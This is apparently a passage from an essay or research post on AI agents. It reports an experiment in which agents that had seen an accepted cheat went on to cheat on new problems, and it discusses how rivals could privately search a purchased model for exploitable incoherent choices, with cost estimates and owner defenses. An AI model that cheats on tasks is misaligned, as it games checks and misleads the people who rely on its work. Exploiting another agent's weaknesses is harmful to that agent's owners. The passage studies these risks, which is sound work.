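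The weak point is whether the behavior persists. Among agents that continued the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure fell to 39 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models hadn't changed, so the habit lasted only as long as the record or conversation that carried it. It could last much longer if developers trained later models on the accepted work, which would build the cheat into those models.

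### Rivals that can search for incoherence

Probably the best reason to expect competition to punish incoherence more severely in AI systems than in states is that a rival may be able to buy access to the same model an AI agent uses and test it in private. The rival could try thousands of series of offers to find one that exploits the model, which nobody can do with a foreign government. If each test costs one cent and one in 5,000 finds an exploitable cycle, the search costs about $50. If the rival then takes $60 from each victim, the first covers the cost of the search, and every other copy of the model has the same weakness.

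The agent's owner has simpler defenses than giving it a single goal, such as a spending limit, a rule against buying back what it has just sold, or Thornley's rule about options already turned down. These work as long as the weaknesses are few and easy to recognize. If rivals kept finding new ones faster than the owner could block them, an agent that routinely checked its choices against one another would have an advantage, as Omohundro expected. An agent that handles a company's purchases for years, against sellers who can test it every day, might face this pressure, but one that books a single flight wouldn't.
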